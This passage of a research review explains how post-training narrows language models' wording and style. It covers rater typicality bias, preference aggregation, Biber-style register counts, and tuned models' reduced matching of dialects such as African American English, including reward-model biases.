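So far the raters' preferences have come from nowhere in particular. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they lean in one direction, towards familiar wording. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have met before and tend to believe what is easy to read. If annotators do the same, the reward for an answer contains a bonus for being typical:

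*r*(*y*) = *r*ₜ(*y*) + α log π₀(*y*).

The first term, *r*ₜ(*y*), is the answer's real merit. The second uses the starting model's own probabilities as a measure of how typical the text is, and α is the strength of the bias. (The full equation also has a noise term, which cancels.) Putting this reward into the earlier solution gives a tuned model proportional to

π₀(*y*)^γ · exp(*r*ₜ(*y*)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

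Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, and raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 increases the large ones relative to the small ones. If the three words for "car" again have equal merit, training without the bias would leave *auto* at 40%, *carro* at 35% and *coche* at 25%. If γ were 5, they would end up at 62%, 32% and 6%. The bias works as a tie-breaker, so it should matter most where many answers are about equally good, as with jokes and stories.

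To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how typical each answer was by its probability under two large base models. An answer's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating were 1.42 to 1.47 times as great if it was more typical by one standard deviation. The estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other.

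An α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1 can't be combined directly to give a γ of 6.7, because the α estimate is based on the average log probability per token and the formula needs the log probability of the whole answer. Some of the apparent bias in the test results may also be a reasonable preference for good writing, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity and clear prose is probably more typical than muddled prose.

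In a second check, five base models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. One of the four datasets used GPT-4 as the judge, so the pattern isn't confined to human raters. This check is weaker because it didn't match the answers for correctness.

If a starting model gives *poné* a lower probability than a verb form that is more common in its training text, a preference for typical text would count against *poné*. This is still a prediction, because the tests didn't compare dialects.

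### One reward for raters who disagree

A reward model gives each answer one score, even when raters disagree because they want different things, so the score is a compromise between them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The rule favours answers that few people object to over answers that some people love and others dislike.

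The driver in Córdoba with the burst tyre could get the same advice in Argentine Spanish, in Mexican Spanish or in Spanish that could come from a manual. In this example, 45% of raters rank the Argentine reply first, the manual-style reply second and the Mexican reply last. Another 45% rank them in the reverse order. The remaining 10% put the manual-style reply first and split evenly on the other two. The manual-style reply therefore beats each regional reply by 55% to 45%, while the regional replies tie with each other. Its reward is higher than theirs by log(0.55/0.45), about 0.2. If the starting model produced the three replies equally often, then at β = 0.1 the tuned model would give the manual-style reply 79% of the time, although only 10% of raters ranked it first.

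The outcome may be defensible for a model that cannot tell where the driver lives, since every rater gets at least their second choice, but raters whose first choice was regional still lose it. This invented example shows how a bland register could emerge from raters who mostly prefer regional ones.

Votes also leave out how much people care. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) gives the example of students asking for advice, a minority of whom have low incomes and badly need to hear about Pell Grants, the US government's grants for poorer students. Preference learning gives this need too little weight because a comparison records which answer a rater chose but not how strongly they preferred it. A speaker who feels insulted by a linguistic form would count the same as one who finds it mildly odd.

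Halpern and colleagues report that many developers reduce several raters' votes to a single majority label before they train the reward model. This can make the problem worse, because a 60/40 split then looks the same as a unanimous verdict. Keeping all the votes may not be enough to prevent this. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models scored the two answers in a contested pair about as far apart as the answers in a pair on which raters agreed, even when training included every annotator's label. If so, the calculation from a 60/40 vote understates the amplification in real systems.

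Much of the apparent conflict between raters may come from asking them to pick a winner. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examined which responses three raters found acceptable for each of 107 prompts. For 79.4% of the prompts, at least two of the three raters accepted more than one response. If a dataset records only the winner, the other acceptable responses count as failures, and training makes them rarer.

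An answer's Borda score also depends on the other answers it is compared with. These usually come from the model itself, which may produce the same answer many times in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues warn that such near-copies can change the rewards of unrelated answers. A model's existing habits can therefore affect how those habits are scored.

### Examples that show only one answer

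SFT can narrow a model even without raters. It minimises −log π(*y*), where *y* is now the example answer. The minimum is zero, which the model reaches when it gives that answer with certainty. If the training set answers a prompt once, with *auto*, a model that fits the data perfectly always writes *auto*. If it answers the prompt a hundred times, with the three words in proportions of 40, 35 and 25, that model uses them in the same proportions. Most prompts in a training set probably come with a single answer, so a model has to learn variety from differences between prompts, and it can't do that if one or two teachers wrote everything in the same style.

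When Dierking and colleagues trained models on just one side, the models chose that side on nearly all held-out test questions after only a small fraction of the first pass through the SFT data. Real SFT data are far more mixed, so a commercial assistant would probably lose variety more slowly.

The layout of the examples may contribute too. Chat models receive every message inside a fixed template, and *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) connects such templates with diversity collapse. This fits the finding that the words "Sure! Happy to help." were enough to make untuned base models repeat themselves.

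### What would remain with perfect data?

If a developer had unlimited judgements from a representative group of people who never chose carelessly, and example answers as varied as good human writing, the loss of variety from narrow SFT data would disappear. So would the loss from crude majority labels, provided that the reward model learned the actual vote shares.

Even with error-free data, majority amplification would remain, because it depends on β. The starting model's habits would also persist, because the formula multiplies them without erasing them, and so would any drift towards the answers the model already tries most often. Pooling would still be a compromise, because recording people's votes more carefully does not resolve their sincere disagreements.

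If "perfect" preference data means that raters judge merit alone, their liking for typical text is an error and the data wouldn't contain it. If it means recording what raters truly enjoy, and they enjoy familiar wording, the liking would remain. *Verbalized Sampling* makes the complementary claim that this bias could narrow a model even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation. Together, the two claims suggest that fixing only the data or only the objective would leave some of the narrowing in place. None of these studies measures how much each cause contributes within a single commercial assistant.

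### A filter without a list

The comparison with dubbing works up to a point. The starting model corresponds to the Mexican base. Where competing forms earn equal rewards, the model's habits remain unchanged after fine-tuning, much as *jalarás ese gatillo* stayed in the dub of *Cloud Atlas* because it sounded normal in Mexico. The reward acts like the filters used in dubbing, making some forms rarer. When it combines ratings from people in different places, it can favour forms that none of them object to, which is close to the dubbers' search for shared words.

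But dubbers work on particular words. The one who replaced *bicho* with *insecto* could have explained that *bicho* is obscene in Puerto Rico. Dubbers can also make exceptions, as they did when they gave the rude young men in the restaurant a Castilian accent. A reward model gives one number to a whole answer, so training may make *poné* less likely even if nobody involved had an opinion about Argentine verbs. Unless a developer's instructions to raters mention regional language, no one has decided which forms should go, so there is no list to consult, and researchers have to count the forms in the models' answers to find out which have become rarer.

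## Do tuned models write in a single neutral style?

Linguists have long counted forms across large collections of text, and several research groups have now applied their main method to language models. The results show fairly clearly how tuned models write, though it is less clear whether "neutral" is the right word for that style.

### Counting grammatical features

Douglas Biber introduced multidimensional analysis in *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988). It starts with 67 features that a program can find in a text, such as past-tense verbs, passives, and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, like "development" and "robustness"). Biber counted them in texts from 23 registers, then used a statistical technique called factor analysis to find groups of features that rise and fall together. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, for example, are both common in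 stories and rare in contracts. Biber treated each group as a dimension and named it after what its features do in a text.

| Dimension | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved: "you", present tense, verbs like "believe" | Informational: nouns, long words |
| 2 | Narrative: past tense, "he" and "she" | Non-narrative |
| 3 | Reference that depends on the situation: "here", "yesterday" | Explicit reference: relative clauses, nominalisations |
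| 4 | Open persuasion: "should", "must" | Neutral exposition |
| 5 | Abstract: passives | Non-abstract |
| 6 | Elaborated on the spot, as in unscripted speech | Tightly integrated |

To score a text, a researcher calculates how many standard deviations each feature lies above or below its average in a reference collection. The researcher then adds the values for features at one end of the dimension and subtracts the values for those at the other. If a chatty email is 1.5 standard deviations above average for "you", 1 above for present-tense verbs and 1 below for nouns, those three features give it 1.5 + 1 − (−1) = 3.5 on the first dimension. A tax guide would probably get a negative score.

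### Base models stay closer to human prose

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, started with 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, news, fiction, speech, blogs and film scripts. They gave each model about 500 words of a text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with what the author had written next. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, and base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3 in two sizes.

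GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as human writers did. One of its sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It also used nominalisations 2.1 times as often as the human writers, but it used passives that don't name an agent only about half as often. The tuned Llama models also overused participial clauses and nominalisations, while the base versions stayed much closer to human rates. The larger models' writing was no closer to human writing than the smaller models' was.

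Using the features, a classifier correctly identified which of seven sources (six models and the human authors) had produced a text 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its mistakes were between two sizes of the same model, and it misclassified only 4.2% of the models' texts as human.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran a similar test on 16 models with a varied collection of British texts. They measured how far each model's continuations shifted on Biber's dimensions. Because a writer's style also drifts within a text, they scaled each shift by the variation between the first and second parts of the human originals. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to human writing overall, with an average shift about as large as the difference between two parts of one human text. An older base model, OpenAI's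 davinci-002, did very well on the third dimension, where most of the others failed.

Most models moved the texts towards the informational end of the first dimension, the explicit end of the third and the non-abstract end of the fifth. Reinhart and colleagues' counts, taken from different texts, show much the same drift, since nominalisations belong to the explicit end of the third dimension and passives to the abstract end of the fifth.

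Both teams told the tuned models to imitate a sample, so they mainly tested how well the models could adopt a given style. The drift shows that a tuned model keeps some of its own habits even when asked to imitate someone else's, but not how it writes when the prompt specifies no style. Meta released versions of Llama from before and after post-training but none from between the stages, so these counts can't show whether SFT or preference tuning changed the grammar.

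Some of the gap may come from the prompts. Milička and colleagues gave base models only the text to continue, but gave tuned models an added instruction to write at least five thousand words. Prompts can matter a good deal. With ChatGPT's long system prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo's style was closer to GPT-4's than to its own style with a short prompt. Fortier and colleagues similarly found that a few assistant-like words narrowed an untuned model's answers.

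### A shared direction, but not a single style

Milička and colleagues describe a consensus in earlier research that there is no single AI language, because each chatbot has its own writing habits, much as a person does. They found that most models drift towards the same "attractors", but by very different amounts. Some reproduced the original style closely, and nearly all handled narrative easily.

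GPT-3.5 Turbo has a chat version and a version that simply continues text. On the first two dimensions, the two versions differed mainly in fiction, while their news and academic prose stayed about the same. The benchmark paper presents this as a comparison with a base model, but *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), the same team's description of its data, explains that developers had tuned the text-continuing version as well. Because both versions were tuned, the comparison doesn't show that tuning harms fiction most.

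The tuned Llama 3.1 gives a better example of convergence, though only in some of its texts. Those texts have nearly the same scores, around −30 on the first dimension and 7.5 on the fourth, but Milička and colleagues regard this clustering as a failure to do the task.

The shifts were much larger in Czech. Claude 3 Opus, the best model in that language, had a normalised shift of almost 40, which even the worst models barely exceeded in English. Hardly any base model could produce usable Czech, so the results cannot separate the effect of tuning from that of a weaker command of the language.

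Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, removed the writing sample from the prompt. They described a situation instead, such as taking part in a creative-writing forum, and left the model to work out how people write there. They tested seven tuned models on conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, stories and news. To compare 600 human texts with 600 from a model, they calculated

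distance² = *H* + *M* − 2*C*,

where *H* is the average similarity among the human texts, *M* is the average similarity among the model's texts, and *C* is the average similarity between the two sets. The distance is zero if the two sets have the same mix of features.

Two samples of human texts were at most about 0.0025 apart on this squared measure. Every model exceeded that distance in every register. The models had particular difficulty with conversation, which they all made less involved than real talk. Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually helped only a little.

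Which model wrote most like people depended on the register. Alibaba's Qwen models came closest in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, came closest in academic and how-to writing. The features of the models' writing generally varied less from text to text than those of people's writing, but in conversation they varied more, whereas a model with one fixed style would vary less in every register.

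Nieth and colleagues suggest that tuning causes part of the distance between the models' writing and human writing, but they tested no base models. Their evidence is that Apertus, tuned on about 4 million examples, was closer to human writing than Llama 3.3, tuned on more than 10 million, in every register except conversation. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence that tuning is the cause.

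They also found, as Reinhart and colleagues did, that models in the same family resemble each other. Milička and colleagues found that models from the same company usually don't. These results may be compatible, because the benchmark covers more than one generation of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a company can change its models' style between releases.

### News with fewer names in it

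Grammar can also become less varied without moving along any of Biber's dimensions. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) looks for this by comparing opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* with paragraphs that models wrote when given the headline and first three words of each article. The older models were base models from 2023 (Llama, Falcon and Mistral). The newer ones, tested in 2025, were tuned (Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3, a later Mistral and GPT-4o).

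A detailed computer grammar of English then identified the constructions in each sentence. To measure their variety, Gude and colleagues borrowed two indices from ecology, where *p* is the share of each species or, here, of each construction:

Shannon: *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*  Simpson: *D* = 1 − Σ *p*²

The Simpson index, *D*, is the chance that two constructions picked at random are different. If a writer used only two constructions, equally often, *H* would be 0.69 and *D* would be 0.5. With a 90/10 split, they would fall to 0.33 and 0.18.

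People used the most varied constructions, followed by the base models and then the tuned ones. The grammar also sorts words into fine classes, such as verbs that take a particular kind of clause. Gude and colleagues call the variety of these classes lexical diversity, a term that usually suggests vocabulary size but does not mean that here. By this measure, the base models were more varied than the journalists, but the tuned models were not. The journalists' writing hardly changed between 2023 and 2025.

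| | *New York Times* | Base models, 2023 | Tuned models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length, in tokens | 22 | 18–19 | 26–30 |
| Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | 32–33% | 35–39% | 1–4% |
| Fragments | 12–13% | 10–13% | 2% |

The tuned models wrote longer sentences, but these were easier to analyse with the computer grammar. The extra length came from adjectives, participial clauses and paired nouns, as in "economic growth and job creation". Journalists used more proper names, measurements and verbs like "said". GPT-4o produced very few quotations.

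Gude and colleagues think the newer models leave out names, dates and measures because this reduces the risk of factual errors. This is plausible, and it makes the loss of detail look less serious. The models were given only a headline and three words, so many of the specifics in the older models' paragraphs were probably invented, and leaving them out may be more honest.

Caution is a weaker explanation for omitting facts when the model was given them. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that models asked to improve a human-written scientific text often remove references and the dates that come with them.

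The study of news can't show that tuning caused the change, because the models, their training data and the prompts all changed together. The base models continued the text, while the tuned models had instructions to act as a professional journalist and write one paragraph of several sentences, for example two or three, which may have encouraged long sentences. The two Mistral models provide the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Average sentence length rose from 18 tokens in the base model to 26 in the tuned one, and the share of short sentences fell from 38% to 4%. The prompt could still explain this difference, but model size can't, because both models have about 7 billion parameters.

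### Neutral, or recognisable in its own right?

Some of these changes resemble what dubbers do. Reinhart and colleagues found that tuned models used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did, much as dubbers removed "fucking money" from *Cloud Atlas*. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays that people wrote with a model's help had 50% fewer pronouns, as impersonal arguments replaced those from personal experience. Even when the researchers asked for minimal edits, the models removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns.

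A larger study had similar results. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that language models make people's writing styles more alike without changing the overall meaning. They warn that this could hide clues to a writer's identity and personality. Marked forms are such clues, so removing them is neutralisation in the sense used in dubbing.

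But tuned models also add words that stand out. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts, which included academic papers and television scripts. Such words look odd in a news report, though not in a novel. The base models' most overused words owed more to chance. For the smaller Llama base model, the most overused word was "Deborah", mostly because one text repeated the name 308 times.

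The benchmark paper includes a memoir passage about the word "hope". The base Llama continued it plainly with "A kind of fear, really, of putting too much on the line." GPT-4.5 called hope "brave, grounding, life-giving". A dubber looking for neutral language would be unlikely to choose the second version because its wording is more noticeable.

If "neutral" means close to the average, base models fit the description better than tuned ones. Gude and colleagues cite an earlier study of the 2023 models in which journalists' grammar differed more from one another's than from any model's, as if each model were an average writer. Tuning seems to move models away from that average. Reinhart and colleagues report that a classifier can usually tell a tuned model's text from a human's with 93% to 98% accuracy. One of their two methods was only about 75% accurate on the base models.

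A style can be recognisable and still be neutral in the dubbing sense. Viewers recognise neutral Spanish when they hear it, but they may be unable to say which country a character comes from. Readers could likewise recognise an assistant's prose as machine-written without being able to tell which region the user comes from. These studies counted grammatical features and general vocabulary, so they can't show whether regional forms also disappear.

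The em dash, which many readers now take as a sign of AI writing, is a less reliable clue. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes in essays by twelve tuned models and in eight published essays by people.

| Writer | Em dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.1 |
| Human essays, average | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0 |

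Even GPT-4.1 fell within the range of the human essays, which was 0.3 to 17.1. OpenAI's rate fell by more than 80% between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, so a reader who learned to spot one model this way would miss the next. Within a single model, though, the habit can be hard to suppress. In one test, GPT-4.1 still used 3.9 per 1,000 words when instructed not to use any.

Freeburg proposes that models learn to mark structure with dashes from markdown, the plain-text formatting common on programming sites, and that preference tuning then makes them do this more or less often. The only before-and-after comparison involves a small Llama model, whose rate fell from 0.5 dashes per 1,000 words to zero. The base rate comes from just four dashes in about 8,000 words. The comparison shows that tuning can remove a punctuation mark, but not that it can introduce one. The companies whose models use the most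 dashes haven't released base versions to check.

### Tone as a written policy

Developers choose some of this style deliberately. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version, describes a default conversational style that is "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and can be adapted, along with default guidance on formatting. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe, in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, still listed personality and style among the defaults the Spec covers. Freeburg also cites a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes in response to users' preferences.

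A request for warmth leaves the choice of words open, unlike a dubbing studio's guidance or the Telenoticias style book, which listed 83 localisms and their replacements. It also doesn't explain the measured style very well, because nobody would ask for nominalisations to sound warm, and the tuned models' conversation was less involved than people's. The dense grammar may be an unplanned result of the examples and judgements used in training, though OpenAI's everyday chat replies could be warmer than the imitations researchers measured.

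OpenAI has since reduced its written rules. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including care and faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision retired much of the detailed style guidance and adjusted some defaults. The revision also added guidance on using context such as conversations and memories to understand what a person wants, and a default of following relevant social norms.

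A model that followed this guidance well would have a less fixed style, because it would adapt its tone to the user and the occasion. But the habit can persist after the rule is removed from the document, because raters can keep rewarding polished, impersonal answers without being told to, and example answers can pass on the style of the models that wrote them. To find out whether the revision has changed anything, researchers would need to give the same prompts to models trained before and after it and count stylistic features in the answers.

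## Do tuned models answer everyone in the standard variety, and can they still do otherwise?

In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) counted regional forms to find out whether tuned models avoid them. One of their requests, written in African American English, comes from someone who usually buys theatre tickets for a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies". The boss says "the budget been canceled this month", and the message ends by asking whether "y'all" have any tips. In this variety, "keep" needs no *-s* and "been" can appear without "has". After preference tuning, a small Olmo 2 model replied that the situation "presents a delicate balance" and suggested scheduling a private conversation with the sister.

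The advice is sound enough, but the wording could have been written for anyone. Kou and colleagues asked whether every user gets such generic wording, at which stage of training it begins, and whether the model could have answered differently.

### The same request in several varieties

The researchers wrote 287 requests for advice, explanations, instructions, opinions, creative writing and small talk, and made nine versions of each with the same content. Six are in British English, Australian English, African American English, Appalachian English, Nigerian Pidgin and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Two are in noticeably informal or formal standard English. The last, in plain standard American English, is the "twin" with which they compare the others. A program made the versions from word lists and from rules based on an atlas of English varieties. Nobody rated how natural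 they sounded, which matters for some of the results.

Ten open model lines answered the requests: four sizes of Olmo 2, two models from the Olmo 3 family, three Tülu models and the older Zephyr. Their developers released a copy after each stage of post-training, and seven also have a public base model. Each copy answered each version of the requests six times.

To measure convergence to the user, a program looks for places in a text where a dialect form could occur. "You don't need no ticket" uses a double negative, while "You don't need a ticket" passes up the chance. The density *D* is the share of such places that the dialect form fills. The convergence ratio is

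(*D* in replies to dialect requests − *D* in replies to twins) / (*D* in dialect requests − *D* in twins).

Suppose dialect forms appear in half the places they could in the requests and 5% of the places they could in the replies, but never in the twins or the replies to them. The ratio is then 0.05/0.5, or 0.1. A ratio of 1 would mean that the replies differ from each other as much as the requests do, and a ratio of 0 would mean that they don't differ at all.

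The program ignores quotations and any run of four words that a reply shares with the request, so repeating the user's phrases doesn't count. It also leaves out features that it often detects by mistake in standard text, such as "keep" without the *-s*, so only "y'all" counts in the theatre request. Replies seldom have enough places where British spellings, Singlish forms or Nigerian Pidgin forms could appear, so for these the researchers compared the number of forms per 100 words instead.

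### How matching fell during training

The results for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model show why the starting point needs care. A base model hasn't been trained to act as an assistant, so researchers have to choose how to present the request. Kou and colleagues tried presenting it as a line in a transcript of a conversation with "a helpful assistant", and also inside the chat template that later versions of the model use.

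| Feature of the request | Base, transcript | Base, chat template | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British spelling | 0.171 | 0.174 | 0.120 | 0.058 |
| Informal standard English | 0.023 | 0.413 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| African American English | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Singlish | 0.004 | 0.055 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The pattern is clearest in British spelling, which the model matched less after SFT and less again after DPO. Each stage accounted for about half of the fall. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then left the ratio almost unchanged at 0.060. The split between SFT and DPO varies by model, and in the smallest Olmo 2 model SFT accounts for about four fifths of the fall.

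The much larger fall in informality, from 0.413 to 0.009, depends on the chat template. In the transcript, even the base model hardly matched informal users. The words "helpful assistant" may act like Fortier and colleagues' cheerful preface, calling up a polite and fairly standard register that the model learned in pretraining.

The DPO stage is easier to judge because the template stays the same before and after it. After DPO, replies matched informal English less in all ten lines and British spelling less in nine. This is good evidence that preference tuning makes replies more standard, although SFT had often already caused much of the shift.

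Formal requests are the exception, as the same model still matched them at 0.141 after DPO. It could therefore become more formal for a formal user, but hardly less formal for a casual one.

After DPO, in 19 of 24 comparisons, models answered dialect speakers slightly less formally than they answered people writing equally informal standard English. Kou and colleagues had also expected models to be more formal with dialect speakers, but none of the comparisons showed this.

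The base models matched little African American English in the requests constructed by rule, so tuning had little matching to remove. The models were also given 225 real tweets in African American English, along with standard English versions translated by people. In the chat template, the 7-billion base model had a matching ratio of 0.150 on the tweets, about nine times its ratio on the constructed requests. After DPO the ratio was 0.009. The constructed requests may therefore understate how much dialect a base model would mirror and how much of that tuning removes. But in the transcript format the base model's ratio on the tweets was only 0.003, so this result also depends on how the text is presented.

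The decline also occurs in models that weren't built for research. Kou and colleagues compared the base and final versions of models from 12 further families, including Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek. The final versions matched informal English less in all 12 families and British spelling less in nine. In the other three, the base versions had matched British spelling weakly.

They also sent 100 of the requests to five deployed chatbots, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The chatbots' scores for matching the user's variety were at most 0.009 for African American English, 0.089 to 0.207 for British spelling, and 0.116 to 0.502 for Nigerian Pidgin. The highest score, from Kimi K2.5, means that its replies to Pidgin speakers differed from its replies to standard speakers about half as much as the requests did. A stigmatised variety can therefore survive post-training in a commercial product,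 perhaps because Pidgin is far enough from standard English for a chatbot to treat it as another language and reply in it.

### A ranking that was there from the start

People adjust their speech to the person they are talking to. According to communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles developed, they tend to do so more readily when the other person's variety has higher status. Kou and colleagues asked whether models do the same. Using earlier research on attitudes, they ranked British English first, Australian English second, and the other four varieties together at the bottom as stigmatised.

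The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model followed this ranking before and after tuning, with a rank correlation of 0.778 for the base model and 0.845 after DPO. Post-training lowered matching overall but didn't create the ranking. The gap between the prestigious and stigmatised varieties shrank during post-training in all ten lines, although the researchers had predicted that preference tuning would widen it.

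These correlations show only that the model matched two kinds of spelling more than it matched the other four varieties. With those four tied at the bottom, 0.845 is the highest value the calculation can produce. Swapping British and Australian English, which share most of their spelling, lowers the value to 0.778.

Social prestige is one possible explanation. Another is that spelling is easier to match, since changing "color" to "colour" doesn't affect the rest of the sentence, while a double negative changes its grammar. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the two explanations.

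*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) suggests why the order might exist so early. African American English was harder to predict than the same content in standard English for each of nine base models from three families, by about 0.56 nats per token on average. (A nat is a unit of surprise based on natural logarithms, and a difference of 0.56 nats means that the average token was a little over half as probable.) Preference tuning multiplies a model's starting probabilities, so forms that start out less probable need a higher reward just to become equally probable.

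### Replies that look alike and an update that doesn't

Two models could answer everyone in standard English even if training had made one less likely to use dialect with anyone and the other particularly unlikely to use it with people who speak it. Their replies wouldn't show this difference, so Kou and colleagues examined how each training stage changed the underlying probabilities.

They took a standard reply and made a dialect version of it, with "your sister, who keep dragging you" in place of "who keeps dragging you". They then measured how much a training stage had raised or lowered the log probability of each version, divided by its length. Each pair of replies followed both the dialect request and its standard twin. If Δ is the change for the dialect reply minus the change for the standard reply, then

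matching bonus = Δ after the dialect request − Δ after the standard request.

Suppose DPO lowers the dialect reply relative to the standard one by 0.04 nats per token when the user writes standard English, and by 0.06 when the user writes African American English, so the matching bonus is −0.02. Training has discouraged the dialect reply for both users, but more strongly for the one writing African American English, who might have welcomed it.

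In the 7-billion Olmo 2 model, the bonus from DPO was −0.018 for African American English and 0.002 for British spelling, which is indistinguishable from zero. The bonus for African American English was negative in nine of the ten lines. Kou and colleagues averaged the bonuses for British and Australian spelling and subtracted those for African American English and Singlish. After adjustment for each reply's length and original probability, the difference was positive in all ten lines, with a pooled value of 0.020. Over a 50-token reply, this adds up to one nat, which multiplies the odds of a matching reply by about 2.7.

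The adjustment matters most for the largest Olmo 2 model (32 billion parameters). Its DPO stage raised the probability of unlikely replies in general, including dialect replies, so the unadjusted comparison favoured the stigmatised varieties. The adjusted comparison agrees with the results for the other nine lines.

This finding is less secure than the fall in matching. The paired comparison that gives ten positive results out of ten wasn't part of the analysis plan Kou and colleagues published in advance. The planned statistical model gave a positive effect in nine lines but a clear one in only two, and its pooled estimate was compatible with no effect. The comparison also has the same weakness as the ranking, since it sets spelling against grammar and vocabulary. However, Singlish particles such as *lah* are words, not constructions, and in seven of the ten lines their bonus had the opposite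 sign to that of British spelling, which counts against a purely grammatical explanation.

DPO "favours British spelling" only relative to African American English. In most model lines, it had little effect on matching British spelling but discouraged matching African American English. Preference tuning didn't introduce this difference. In two Olmo 2 models, the unadjusted gap was larger for the SFT stage than for DPO.

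The replies are also slightly less uniform than the contrast suggests, because tuned models still match some British spelling, though almost no African American English. This difference grew when the instructions told the 7-billion-parameter model to match the user's style without naming a variety. Its matching rose from 0.058 to 0.104 for British spelling and from 0.001 to 0.003 for African American English.

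None of this seems to come from examples that deal with dialect. A detector for African American English and Singlish flagged only 0.81% of the prompts in that model's preference data, some of them wrongly. In 87% of the pairs whose prompts it flagged as African American English, the chosen and rejected answers had the same density of dialect forms. Such prompts are also rare in real conversations. Kou and colleagues estimate that about 0.12% of opening messages in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with ChatGPT, contain one of the African American English features they count. The standard default must have spread mostly from other prompts, much as preferring a safe answer about a burst tyre could discourage an Argentine verb.

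### What reward models do with dialect

Unlike DPO, RLHF produces a separate reward model that can be inspected. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English, which they call African American Language. They started with 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used rules to translate the prompts and answers into the dialect. A reward model is accurate on a prompt if it scores the better answer higher.

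Accuracy fell in all 17 models, by an average of 4 percentage points and a maximum of 7. The drop was statistically significant in 12 of them. Some of the new mistakes would matter to a user. When the question was in mainstream English, one model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave the PIN of a partner's phone. When the question was changed to "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the answer with the PIN higher.

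Mire and colleagues then compared scores for the same answer in the two varieties. When the prompt was in African American English, all 17 models gave the mainstream answer the higher score, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. Using these reward models in RLHF would reward a model for answering in the mainstream variety even when the user wrote in African American English.

The translations weaken this conclusion. They change grammar and respell words to show pronunciation. Speakers who had checked the respelling method rated its output 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. A reward model might be penalising text that looks odd rather than African American English as people write it.

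Mire and colleagues also tested reward models on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets. Six models scored the mainstream versions higher, nine scored the African American versions higher, and two showed no clear difference. Tweets without a prompt are unusual input for a reward model, so this isn't a fair test of how the models score chatbot replies. Still, the large and uniform penalty appeared only in text that a program had written.

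Yang gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in standard and African American English, pairing both versions with the same correct answer, and compared the scores. Scores were higher for the standard version of algorithm problems and for the dialect version of logic and planning problems, with no reliable difference in mathematics. Every model scored the standard version higher in some subjects and the dialect version higher in others, and all the effects were small.

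Training history also affected which variety the reward models favoured. In one family, the version built on a base model favoured standard English, while the version built on an instruction-tuned model favoured the dialect.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Mire and colleagues varied the dialect of the answer, while Yang varied the dialect of the question. RLHF compares a model's possible answers to the same question, so a penalty that applies equally to all of them cancels out. Yang's result is therefore evidence that reward models handle dialect inconsistently, but it is little evidence about which dialect they would train a model to write.

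Yang also scored single words and word fragments as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Those found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than those found only in standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". She concludes that any bias against dialect in longer texts must come from context rather than individual words. That may be right, but the two lists also differ in meaning, and "Calculate" is a poor answer to that question in any variety.

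If reward models specifically discouraged matching the user's variety, their penalty for African American English should be larger when the user writes it. In 13 of the 17 models that Mire and colleagues tested, the penalty was slightly smaller. These models seem to score translated text in the mainstream variety higher whichever variety the user writes. That would be enough to produce uniform standard replies, but it doesn't explain the negative matching bonus that Kou and colleagues found in most DPO updates.

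### Asking for African American English

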